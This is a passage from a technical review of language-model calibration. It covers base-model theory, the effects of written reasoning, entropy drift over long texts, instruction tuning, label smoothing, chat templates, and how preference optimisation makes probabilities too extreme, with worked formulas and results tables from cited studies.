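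A base model can be calibrated without knowing much, like the constant spam filter in the first section. Kalai and colleagues use the example of facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They expect a base model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong if 20 per cent of those in the training data appear only once. The model may spread its probability over many dates, which is good calibration, but it still writes a single date when it has to answer.

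### From tokens to answers

Calibrated token probabilities are enough to give calibrated answers to multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one token. But the answer to an open question can be worded in many ways, and there is no obvious reason why calibrated tokens should produce calibrated answers. Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of when they do.

Like sampled confidence, it groups responses with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". A group's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its strings, and the model's confidence is the probability of its largest group. The adjustments are rules such as "when the largest group has a probability of 70 per cent, multiply the probability of every string in it by 0.64", with a separate factor for each level of confidence. The central theorem is that a model is perfectly calibrated over the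 groups if and only if no such rule would lower its log loss. This holds for any model, grouping and set of questions, and a second version covers models that are only close to calibrated.

A language model writes one token at a time, so it can't apply such a rule directly and has to spread the adjustment over the tokens. Let g be the chance that the finished response will fall in the largest group if the model writes a particular token next. The model must multiply that token's probability by s·g + (1 − g) and then rescale the probabilities. If s is 0.64, the first token "Paris", with g = 1, gets a factor of 0.64, and "Rome", with g = 0, gets a factor of 1. "The" could begin a sentence about either city, and if its g is 0.7, its factor is about 0.75.

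The model must therefore be able to predict, before writing anything, how its answers will divide among the groups, though it doesn't need to know which answer is right. This prediction is easy for a question about the capital of France but may be impossible for a long calculation.

The full argument has three steps, with different support for each.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model that can predict how its own answers divide among the groups can easily learn the adjustment | Proof of a weaker claim: a small circuit can compute the adjustment from those predictions |
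| Pretraining leaves no gain that is easy to learn | Assumption, with a related proof for training that finds the best network of a given size |
| A model with no such gain left is calibrated over the groups | Proof, in both directions |

The weak point is the step from what a network could represent to what training will find. Even if a small circuit exists, gradient descent may not reach it. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore call the whole mechanism a conjecture and rely on experiments to support it.

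The theory also covers only the top-answer curve. Calibrating the probabilities of every group at once would take a family of adjustments too large for a model to learn from its training data. A base model's top-answer curve can therefore lie on the diagonal while its all-options curve shows a bias.

### Direct answers

The theory predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly, but not for models that reason in writing first or whose later training doesn't use log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five solved examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence,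 or written reasoning followed by an answer.

They used the sampled confidence described in the previous section, with up to 10,000 questions from each dataset. They smoothed the curves with a fixed bandwidth of 5 percentage points, which avoids the drawback of the automatic bandwidth rule.

Nearly all the base models that answered directly were close to the diagonal on all four datasets. Whether they answered in a word or a sentence made little difference, as the theory predicts, since both styles lead to the same groups. The SimpleQA result is the most striking because its compilers chose questions that were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so a habitually confident model would fall far below the diagonal there.

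A second experiment tested the condition that the model can predict its own answers. The researchers added a small adapter to each of five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model. An adapter is a set of extra weights that can be trained while the original model stays fixed. They trained it to reproduce, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of final answers that the original model gave in 50 attempts. Even when the original model reasoned before answering, the adapter had to predict this distribution without reasoning. They measured failure as the adapter's log loss on held-out questions minus the entropy of the original model's answers. This difference is zero for a perfect imitation. The test therefore predicts calibration without using the correct answers.

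Five model sizes and three answer styles gave 15 cases. The original model was well calibrated in the cases where the adapter imitated the answers well, and poorly calibrated in the rest. The adapter failed in the cases with written reasoning and in one other, where the 0.5-billion-parameter model answered in full sentences. That last case supports the theory because imitation and calibration were both poor even without written reasoning. But 15 cases from one model family and one dataset are not many, and most of the contrast comes from written reasoning, which also differs from direct answers in length and format.

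### Reasoning before the answer

The base models in the previous section that reasoned in writing about mathematics had curves above the diagonal, because their most common answer was nearly always right but had only a weak plurality. The same models were calibrated on the same kinds of problem when they answered immediately, so the mathematics did not cause the miscalibration.

Suppose 30 of a model's 50 written solutions reach the right answer, and the other 20 contain slips that lead to various wrong numbers. The most common answer is right, but its sampled confidence is only 60 per cent. The model could lower its loss by putting more weight on solutions that end in the most common answer. But to do that from the first token, it would have to predict the solutions' final answers before working through any of them, and a model that could do so would have little need for the reasoning.

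*A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite fault in LLaMA base models tested on reasoning questions, with worked examples that gave an explanation before each answer. On OpenBook QA, a set of elementary science questions, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 39 per cent with no examples to 56 per cent with one, but its ECE also rose, from 0.036 to 0.231. Many of the wrong answers had high confidence.

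The results probably disagree because the two groups measured different kinds of confidence. Zhang and colleagues read the probability of the answer token after a single explanation, which may have nearly determined the answer by then. In the example above, each of the 50 solutions might end with a 99 per cent probability on its own conclusion. Token confidence would then be 99 per cent for responses that are right 60 per cent of the time, placing the model far below the diagonal, although sampled confidence placed it far above. The two groups used different models and questions, so this is only a plausible reconciliation. Even so, an analyst can't conclude from either shape that a model that reasons before answering has had any training after pretraining.

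### Model size and the format of the question

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger base models were better calibrated. They tested four models, with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, mainly on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large and varied collection. Calibration error fell with size in almost all cases, and fell further when the prompt included five solved examples. The largest model's curve lay close to the diagonal.

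Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend. Among base models that answered directly, calibration error was unrelated to accuracy, which they used as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish training details. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were already well calibrated. They note that the earlier results concern next-token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, while theirs concern answers grouped by meaning.

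One possible explanation is that multiple choice requires the extra skill of matching an answer to its letter. A small model may represent an answer as likely without being able to do this reliably. Estimating confidence by sampling free-text answers doesn't require this skill. Results on ordinary text fit this explanation, since even small models have little calibration error there to remove. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that next-token ECE was 0.8 percentage points lower in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 than in the 0.5-billion version, and found no clear difference between the 14- and 72-billion versions.

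Even the largest model that Kadavath and colleagues tested did worse on unusual question formats. When they replaced the last option on MMLU, a four-option test of broad knowledge, with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply. A separate calibration curve for that option showed that the model gave it too little probability, and twenty solved examples didn't fix this. Their explanation is that a model can normally compare concrete options with one another, while "none of the above" requires it to judge each of the others independently. When they turned the BIG Bench questions into true-or-false questions, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated over most of the range but overconfident near 0 and 100 per cent.

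These base models are therefore already biased against one option and too extreme at the ends of the scale, two faults that an analyst might blame on later training. A comparison between a base model and a model trained from it has to use the same question format for both and start from the base model's actual curve instead of an assumed diagonal.

### Questions unlike the training text

The argument from easy gains applies to text like the model's training data, and even there it implies calibration only on average. A model that was overconfident about chemistry and underconfident about law could have an average error of zero. Nakkiran and colleagues show that calibration on each subject requires adjustments that depend on the subject as well as the confidence. A model can learn these if it can easily tell the subjects apart. It probably can for their four datasets, but this is less likely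 for differences that don't show up in the wording of a question.

The prompt can also be unlike the text a model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of solved examples in prompts for SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

| Solved examples | Accuracy, LLaMA-30B | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0.083 |
| 1 | 93% | 0.163 |
| 4 | 96% | 0.112 |
| 8 | 96% | 0.080 |

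A single example made the model far more accurate but doubled its calibration error, and seven more examples removed the added error. The variety of the examples also mattered. With eight different examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had an ECE of 0.064. Repeating one example instead gave an ECE of 0.111 or 0.219, depending on how it was repeated.

In experiments by Kadavath and colleagues, log loss produced calibration only where the data supported it. They added an output to their models to estimate the probability that the model could answer a given question. They trained it with log loss on trivia questions, using 30 attempts at each question to determine how often the model was right. For the largest models, this output was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. On other tasks its calibration was often poor, mostly because the probabilities were too low. On Lambada, where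 the task is to supply the last word of a passage, they were too low almost throughout. Training on three more tasks improved calibration on school mathematics, which was not among them, but the output went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The loss function was the same each time, so the direction of the error depended on the data.

Common misconceptions are a different problem because the training text itself is misleading. Log loss rewards a model for predicting what people write. If 80 per cent of the documents that mention a subject repeat a myth about it, a model that has learned those documents perfectly will give the myth a probability of 80 per cent. On a broad set of questions, cases where the majority is right may balance these out. A test made up only of popular myths has no such cases, so the curve falls below the diagonal.

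TruthfulQA is a test of this kind, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be miscalibrated on it. But Kadavath and colleagues found their larger models fairly well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the possible answers with letters. Listing the true answer next to the myth may be enough to change the probabilities, or the list may make the prompt resemble an exam, where myths are usually the wrong option. Neither effect would help a model that has to answer without a list.

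### Errors that build up over long texts

During pretraining, a model predicts the next token of a document somebody else wrote. When it generates text, each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next, so a small error can lead it into unfamiliar text, where further errors are more likely.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's average log loss on human text with its average entropy on text it generates. Log loss is higher when the model assigns less probability to what people wrote, and entropy is higher when its next-token probabilities are more spread out. A model is entropy-calibrated if the two averages are equal. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that if a model's next-token probabilities are calibrated, its log loss on human text equals its average entropy on that same text. Any gap between the two averages must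 then come from differences between the model's text and human text, so a next-token curve drawn from human documents won't reveal it.

The researchers gave base models of up to 72 billion parameters the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a short story or a programming solution, and let them continue for up to 1,024 tokens. Log loss on the human-written continuations stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of the models' own continuations kept rising. The researchers associate this excess entropy with incoherent text. They call it underconfidence because the model spreads its probability over too many continuations. It may also contribute to the scattered answers base models give when they reason at length.

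Larger models were hardly better on prose. The error shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for code. Taken literally, these exponents mean that halving the error would require a model about ten times larger for code and a million times larger for prose.

Cao and colleagues explain the difference by how often rare tokens occur. In their simplified model, a text goes wrong once it includes a token that appeared only once in training. If the frequency of the r-th most common token is proportional to 1/r^α, the chance of producing a token seen only once is proportional to the amount of training data raised to the power 1/α − 1. For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data barely helps. For code, α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3. The measured exponents are near these predictions, but they come from only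 three datasets and differ between older and newer model families.

Theory only weakly limits this drift. A 2020 bound by Braverman and colleagues allows the gap between entropy and log loss to grow with the square root of the text's length, so a text four times as long can have about twice the gap. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates the bound and notes that, in the worst case, even a small log loss gives little control over what a model generates.

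Developers usually deal with the problem by making unlikely tokens even less likely, for instance by lowering the temperature, which sharpens all the probabilities. Cao and colleagues found that this reduced the entropy but raised the log loss on human text, and that instruction tuning had the same two effects. They also prove that a correction can reduce the entropy without raising the log loss, provided that one can train accurate predictors of how much entropy will follow each possible next token. Their procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position in the text and every token in the vocabulary. Much as with written reasoning, the adjustment that would lower the loss depends on text the model hasn't written yet.

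## Instruction tuning: added confidence and the chat format

Researchers who compare released chat models with their base versions nearly always find that the chat models are overconfident, even though instruction tuning minimises log loss, just as pretraining does, and so should preserve calibration. This is partly because minimising log loss has a different effect when the training data is a small set of example responses, and partly because most chat models have also been through other kinds of training.

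### How log loss can add confidence

Pretraining text is so varied that most test questions resemble some of it, but instruction tuning uses a much narrower set of requests and responses. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) attributes the loss of calibration to the mismatch between tuning examples and test questions. A model can fit the tuning examples well and still be miscalibrated on a test that looks different.

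Training on the same examples repeatedly can make overconfidence worse. Suppose a group of similar requests has two acceptable answers, and the example responses give A in 70 per cent of cases and B in the rest. On the first pass, the model does best by putting 70 per cent on A. After several passes it may recognise individual requests. Because each request comes with only one response, the model can then lower its training loss by putting nearly all the probability on that response. If it then gives A 95 per cent on new requests of the same kind, its log loss there is 0.93, compared with 0.61 for a model that gives A 70 per cent. The early stopping that helps keep base models calibrated would prevent this.

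The number of passes can also change how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measures this with a ratio that is 0 if confidence is no better than chance at picking out errors and 1 if it is perfect. On SQuAD, a reading test, the ratio for average token probability rose from 0.064 before tuning to 0.364 after one pass, and was 0.345 after the full run. The ratio for another confidence score fell over the same stages, from 0.094 to −0.039 and then to −0.238.

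Fine-tuning a model on questions it can already answer may harm its calibration more than fine-tuning it on questions it can't. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, sorted questions from OpenBookQA by whether Llama-3-8B could already answer them, then trained the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of the questions it could answer. Calibration got worse as that share rose, and a share of one in five was enough to start the decline. When the model trained on questions it could already answer, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps but its confidence kept rising. When it trained on the other questions, accuracy and confidence rose together.

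However, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which tuning on new facts led to hallucination. Removing a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA. The model in these experiments had already been instruction-tuned, so the results show how further tuning adds confidence, which may differ from how a base model first acquires it.

The tone of the examples may matter too. If none of the responses contains "I think" or "probably", training with log loss teaches the model never to write those words, however little it knows about the question. This should affect verbalised confidence more than token confidence, because log loss still penalises a model that puts 95 per cent on answers that are right 70 per cent of the time. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments in this section don't test it, because they vary the data and the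 training method rather than the tone.

Huang and colleagues favour an explanation based on features, the numbers a model computes from a text before it chooses a token. They use a theorem by Oh and colleagues (2024) that puts an upper limit on calibration error for unfamiliar data. The limit rises as the features become more redundant, and earlier studies found that fine-tuning makes features less varied. The argument is only suggestive, since a higher limit doesn't mean the error has risen. The theorem also assumes that every pair of features has a Gaussian joint distribution.

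A loss of variety could also harm resolution. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* suggests that training reasoning models on a teacher's worked solutions makes the models' own solutions so alike that right and wrong ones may have similar confidence.

### The effect of the data, and label smoothing

To measure the effect of instruction tuning alone, a researcher has to start with a base model and stop before any later training stage. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models this way, using two public collections of examples, OpenHermes and the Tülu 3 mixture. They repeated each run with label smoothing, a change to the training target that discourages extreme probabilities. The table gives the ECE on GlobalMMLU, a version of the MMLU knowledge test in 42 languages.

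| Model | Base | OpenHermes | OpenHermes, smoothed | Tülu 3 | Tülu 3, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.038 |

Tuning added between 1 and 5 points of error in the two larger models, but 13 or 27 points in the smallest. For Yoruba, which doesn't appear in the tuning data, tuning raised confidence without changing accuracy, so the added confidence carried over to a language in which the model had learned nothing new.

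Instruction tuning can also reduce calibration error. On MMLU-ProX, a harder test in 29 languages with up to ten options per question, Mistral's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.132 with OpenHermes and 0.129 with Tülu 3. Its accuracy rose from 24 per cent to 28 and 31 per cent respectively, which probably offset the extra confidence.

In the same group's 2025 experiments, the choice of tuning data changed the calibration error about threefold but hardly affected accuracy, the score that developers usually report. Llama-3-8B had an ECE of 0.113 on the English MMLU after tuning on the Alpaca dataset, 0.050 after Tülu 3 and 0.038 after OpenHermes. Its accuracy was 64 or 65 per cent each time.

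Label smoothing works by changing what the model tries to predict. In ordinary tuning, the target gives 100 per cent to the token in the example and nothing to any other. With a smoothing rate β and a vocabulary of K tokens, the target becomes:

target = (1 − β) × ordinary target + β/K

Label smoothing with a typical β of 0.1 leaves just over 90 per cent of the target probability on the example's token and spreads the rest evenly over the other tokens in the vocabulary. If a token's true probability is p, the model minimizes its expected loss by assigning that token (1 − β)p + β/K, where K is the vocabulary size, so 70 per cent becomes about 63 per cent. Smoothing therefore makes a model less confident, which helps calibration when the model would otherwise be overconfident.

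In a multiple-choice test, however, the analyst usually rescales the probabilities of the options to add up to 100 per cent. This cancels most of that reduction, so the benefit must come from something else. A model computes a score for every token and turns the scores into probabilities. Huang and colleagues prove that smoothing acts roughly like a penalty on the gap between the highest score and the average one. This limits how large the gap grows, and large gaps produce extreme probabilities.

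They also found that smoothing helped Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters less than the 8-billion version. They argue that a small model with a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probability enough to become very overconfident, so smoothing has little to correct. Gemma-2-2B doesn't fit this explanation, because it is small and has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, yet it became the most overconfident of the tuned models and gained the most from smoothing. They attribute the exception to Gemma 2's cap on its scores, but a cap should make extreme probabilities harder to reach.

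### Weights or chat template?

Released chat models often show a larger loss of calibration, which may be partly due to their prompts. A chat model's prompt normally uses a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, while a base model gets plain text. Comparing the two in their usual formats therefore changes both the model and the prompt.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated these effects in six pairs of open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They tested each base model on MMLU, then its tuned version with the same plain prompt, then the tuned version with its template. Average ECE rose by 13.1 points with tuning and by a further 2.7 points with the template. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

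| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 62.81% | 0.0664 | 0.1706 |
| Tuned, no template | 68.77% | 0.1176 | 0.1890 |
| Tuned, with template | 69.12% | 0.1666 | 0.2005 |

The tuned model answered more questions correctly, but its Brier score got worse because it was too confident when it was wrong.

Results for individual models varied widely around the average. Tuning added 32 points to the ECE of Gemma 3 4B and 20 points to that of Qwen3 4B, but only 2 points to that of Llama 3.1 70B. In both Llama models, the template added about as much error as the tuning did, while in Qwen3 4B the template added almost none.

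The smaller changes could be due to chance. Fifteen of the 18 accuracies correspond to a whole number of right answers out of 285, which suggests the test had only 285 questions. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 5 points on a test that small, so the base models may be better calibrated than they look.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say they calculated these scores over all four options, but the numbers look more like scores for the top answer alone. Gemma 3 4B with its template was right 58 per cent of the time and had a Brier score of 0.416. A model with that accuracy that always put 100 per cent on one option would score 0.21 over all four options and 0.42 over its top answers. The results are therefore good evidence of overconfidence in the chosen answer, but we can't tell from them whether the cause is extremity or a bias toward that answer.

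*The Alignment Paradox* makes the same three-way comparison on 22,267 open trivia questions. It counts only wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95 per cent.

| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

In the paper's own counts, the template was responsible for about half of the added errors in Mistral, two thirds in Qwen and 85 per cent in Llama. These counts don't support its conclusion that the change in weights accounts for most of the overconfidence. A count at the top of the scale can exaggerate a small change, because a slight increase in confidence may move many answers above 95 per cent. But the template clearly matters too much to leave out of the comparison.

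### Verbalised confidence and the variety of explanations

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, and again the tuned versions did worse. The average ECE of these percentages was 0.39 in the base models, 0.55 after tuning and 0.61 with the template as well. But Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that tuning often improved the calibration of written percentages. They compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three multiple-choice tests. The ECE of the models' answer probabilities rose in all nine comparisons, while the ECE of their written percentages fell in six.

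Instruction tuning can lower a model's ECE while switching it from underconfident to overconfident, as it did for Llama on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The base model's written confidence averaged 49 per cent and the tuned model's 90 per cent, while both were right 82 per cent of the time. Tuning therefore moved average confidence from 33 points below accuracy to 8 points above it, and the ECE fell from 33.0 to 8.5 points.

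The two studies also measured confidence in different answers. Proskurina and colleagues measured each model's confidence only in the option it had chosen. That confidence started low, so raising it could improve calibration. In the study with the opposite result, the models had to rate all four options in turn. Three of the four are wrong, so a general rise in confidence harms calibration much more.

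Proskurina and colleagues tested whether more confident models also explain themselves in less varied words by sampling five explanations for each answer. The explanations became more alike after tuning in all nine comparisons. On the one test where they checked, this remained true when both versions chose the same answer and the explanations were equally long. Another measure, the share of distinct word pairs, fell in six comparisons and rose in three. Neither measure consistently tracked the changes in calibration, so repetitive wording is a poor guide to miscalibration. These measures of wording are also weak evidence about the variety of a model's internal features.

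### Separating instruction tuning from later training

The large effects in released models seem to conflict with the results of Nakkiran and colleagues in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They compared the Mistral-7B base model with two models derived from it, one with supervised instruction tuning and one with supervised tuning and then DPO. The base and supervised models were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO model was clearly miscalibrated. This fits their theory, which applies only to training with log loss.

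The conflict comes mostly from the meaning of "instruction-tuned". Developers who release an "instruct" model have usually also applied preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. *Know When You're Wrong* states that nearly all modern language models end their training with reinforcement learning, and gives Qwen3 as an example. Comparing a base model with a released chat model therefore measures the combined effect of every later stage. The 13.1 points are an average over such models, so they don't measure the effect of supervised tuning alone.

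Tülu 3 allows a cleaner separation, because a copy of the model exists for each stage. *The Alignment Paradox* gives these results for answers with a confidence of at least 95 per cent:

| Stage | Share of questions | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.8% | 96% |
| After supervised tuning | 14.4% | 92% |

Supervised tuning more than doubled the number of very confident answers, while their accuracy fell by only 4 points. Confident errors rose from 63 to 258, then to 852 after DPO and reinforcement learning. Supervised tuning accounts for about a quarter of the total increase.

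A second lineage, based on Mistral-7B, is harder to interpret. Supervised tuning cut its confident errors from 186 to 13, mainly because the tuned model answered in full sentences. The study averages confidence over all the tokens of an answer, so uncertainty about the choice of ordinary words such as "official" lowers the average even when the model is confident about the fact. With a confidence threshold of 80 per cent, errors rose slightly, from 1,341 to 1,473. The study also reports that the probabilities for the first token became more concentrated, but this would happen to any model that learned to start most of its answers with "The", whether or not it had become more confident about the facts.

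Supervised training can repair calibration when its examples match the test. *Know When You're Wrong* trained Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, on examples from the seven tasks used for testing. Average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034. Training on the same data reduced it only to 0.117 with DPO and to 0.135 with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a similar contrast. GRPO models remained extremely overconfident, while supervised training brought ECE down to about 7 per cent on a test of common sense and 4 per cent on content moderation. The benefit of supervised training extended to data unlike the training set.

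Instruction tuning should therefore make a model's probabilities slightly too extreme, with a calibration slope somewhat below 1. In models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, it typically adds a few points of calibration error, depending on the examples and the training recipe. If the top-answer curve is 20 points below the diagonal, a later stage of training is the more likely cause, but this is not a rule, since instruction tuning alone raised Gemma-2-2B's ECE from 0.051 to 0.317.

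## Preference optimisation: why probabilities become too extreme

The best-known evidence that later training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots GPT-4's calibration curves on a subset of MMLU before and after post-training. The pretrained model's curve follows the diagonal closely, with a calibration error of 0.007. After post-training, the error is 0.074, about ten times as large.

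These all-options curves include the probabilities of A, B, C and D for every question, which makes the error look smaller than it would for the chosen answer alone. If the chosen answers get 15 points too much probability on average, the other three options together get 15 points too little, and the average gap over the four options is about 7.5 points. If OpenAI calculated the error over the same options as the curve, an error of 0.074 would therefore mean that the chosen answers were about 15 points overconfident.

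The two versions of GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, so post-training seems to have changed the model's confidence much more than its knowledge. But OpenAI published almost nothing about the training, so we can't tell from the curves which stage of post-training was responsible. Preference optimisation is the leading candidate because its effect on probabilities follows from its objective.

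### From comparisons to probabilities

Suppose a request has two possible answers, y and y′, and a share p of raters prefer y. In RLHF, the reward model gives each answer a score r. Developers usually assume that the share of raters who prefer y depends only on the difference between the scores (the Bradley–Terry model):

log-odds of p = r(y) − r(y′)

The reward model trains on the raters' choices with log loss, so the best reward model reproduces the raters' split, and its probabilities are not yet too extreme. If 80 per cent of raters prefer y, its score for y is 1.39 higher than its score for the alternative.

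The distortion comes from the next step, in which the language model learns to maximise

average reward − β × distance from the reference model

The reference model is usually the instruction-tuned model that training starts from. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much more probability the new model assigns to its own answers than the reference model does. Without this penalty, the best policy would be to give the higher-scoring answer every time, even if only 51 per cent of raters preferred it, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

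Let q be the new model's probability for y and q₀ the reference model's. The quantity to maximise is then

q·r(y) + (1−q)·r(y′) − β·[q·log(q/q₀) + (1−q)·log((1−q)/(1−q₀))]

Its derivative with respect to q is r(y) − r(y′) − β × (log-odds of q − log-odds of q₀). This is zero when

log-odds of q = log-odds of q₀ + (1/β) × log-odds of p

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the same result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, in the form π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·p^(1/β), where π is the new model's probability and π_ref is the reference model's. The result applies to DPO as well as RLHF. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. The next table gives the new model's probability for y when the reference model considers the two answers equally likely.

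| Raters who prefer y | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

With DPO the optimum can be even more extreme. A preference dataset usually contains only one judgement for each pair, so the preferred answer's observed share is 100 per cent and its log-odds are infinite. The loss on the pair keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens. In practice the gap stays finite because training ends and the model has to fit many other pairs with the same weights. The poorly calibrated DPO version of Mistral-7B in the previous section is consistent with this.

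### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a model virtually ignores minority preferences. They trace it to the reference model rather than to the exponent. Even if β is 1, the new model's odds are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. If the reference model gives y 99 per cent but only 30 per cent of raters prefer it, the new model will still give y about 98 per cent. If the reference model gives an answer no probability, the new model will give it none either, however many raters prefer it.

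To see how often this matters, Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and calculated the reference model's relative probability for each. Most were close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences between the same responses were spread much more evenly. They suspect length is part of the reason, because each extra token lowers a response's probability. The collapse should therefore matter less for multiple-choice questions, where every answer is a single letter, than for free text.

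The formula applies to requests on which the model has trained, and an exam question about chemistry probably isn't one of them. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that preference collapse will carry over to calibration tests, but *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports empirical evidence that it does, appearing as overconfidence.

The other gap is between preference and truth. An answer that 80 per cent of raters prefer doesn't necessarily have an 80 per cent chance of being right. The other 20 per cent may have misread the question, in which case near-certainty could be justified. Slocum and colleagues make a similar point about their own training data, in which raters disagree 37 per cent of the time, probably in large part through random error. Giving the majority extra weight helps remove this noise. The exponent harms calibration only when the majority's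 answer is right less often than the new probability implies.

### Two predictions for the curve

Preference optimisation adds 1/β times the log-odds of p to the reference model's log-odds. Its effect on the calibration curve depends on what determines the raters' preferences.

They might follow the reference model's own probabilities, so that raters tend to prefer the answers it already considers likely. Suppose the log-odds of p are always c times the log-odds of q₀. Then

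new log-odds = (1 + c/β) × reference log-odds

All the log-odds grow by the same factor. If the reference model was calibrated, the new calibration curve has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1/(1 + c/β), so the only calibration error is that the probabilities are too extreme. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature T = 1 + c/β restores the original curve exactly. The model keeps its original ranking of the answers, so its accuracy doesn't change.

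Alternatively, raters may respond to style, or to whether an answer agrees with the user (the cause of sycophancy). The amount added to an answer's log-odds then varies from question to question and has little to do with how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose that, on a group of questions, the reference model gives an answer a probability of 70 per cent and is right 70 per cent of the time. Raters like the answer's style in half of the questions, which adds 2 to its log-odds, and dislike it in the other half, which subtracts 2.

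| Style of the answer | Before | After | After dividing by T = 3.4 | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked | 70% | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| Disliked | 70% | 24% | 42% | 70% |

The temperature that corrects the probabilities in the first half leaves those in the second half far too low. No temperature could raise them above 50 per cent, because dividing log-odds by a positive number never changes their sign. Accuracy also falls, because the model now favours the wrong answer on the questions where raters disliked the style.

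Both mechanisms can produce the same curve. When an analyst pools many questions with different shifts, the most extreme probabilities are mostly ones that style has pushed outward, so those answers are right less often than the probabilities imply and the slope falls below 1. A better test is to fit a temperature on one set of questions and apply it to another. If the distortion is a pure change of slope, the same temperature should work on both.

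### One temperature for three tests

Kadavath and colleagues did something close to this in 2022, in what they call a quick experiment. They used one of their own base models after it had been trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its calibration was very poor, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three tests. On a yes-or-no question, this temperature turns a stated 97 per cent into 80 per cent. It corresponds to a slope of about 0.4 for the fitted line before correction.

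The result supports the first prediction, and so does the finding that GPT-4's exam accuracy hardly changed. But a multiple-choice format makes a pure change of slope more likely, because a letter has no tone or length for raters to like. In free-text answers, the same model could have had shifts that differed from question to question, and this experiment wouldn't have detected them. Kadavath and colleagues also warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't correct.

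A temperature of 2.5 is far below the formula's optimum. If raters favoured each answer as strongly as the reference model did (c = 1), the formula would require a temperature of 11 for a β of 0.1 and 101 for a β of 0.01. To get 2.5 with a β of 0.1, c would have to be 0.15. Only 55 per cent of raters would then prefer an answer to which the reference model gave a probability of 80 per cent.

Training may also have stopped well short of the optimum. Xiao and colleagues describe early stopping as one of OpenAI's apparent defences against over-optimisation, though they argue it can't entirely remove the bias because the target is biased. If early stopping is the explanation, more training with the same reward should flatten the curve further. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the distortion better than its size.

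*Restoring Calibration* examines how far training can go before calibration becomes hard to recover. It uses bounds on ECE to divide models into calibratable and non-calibratable regimes. In the calibratable regime, calibration-aware fine-tuning can make a model well calibrated without reducing its performance. Models enter the non-calibratable regime when developers fine-tune them further for better performance. For these models, the paper adds an ECE penalty, estimated with the EM algorithm (a procedure that alternates between inferring unknown quantities and refitting the model), to the training loss.

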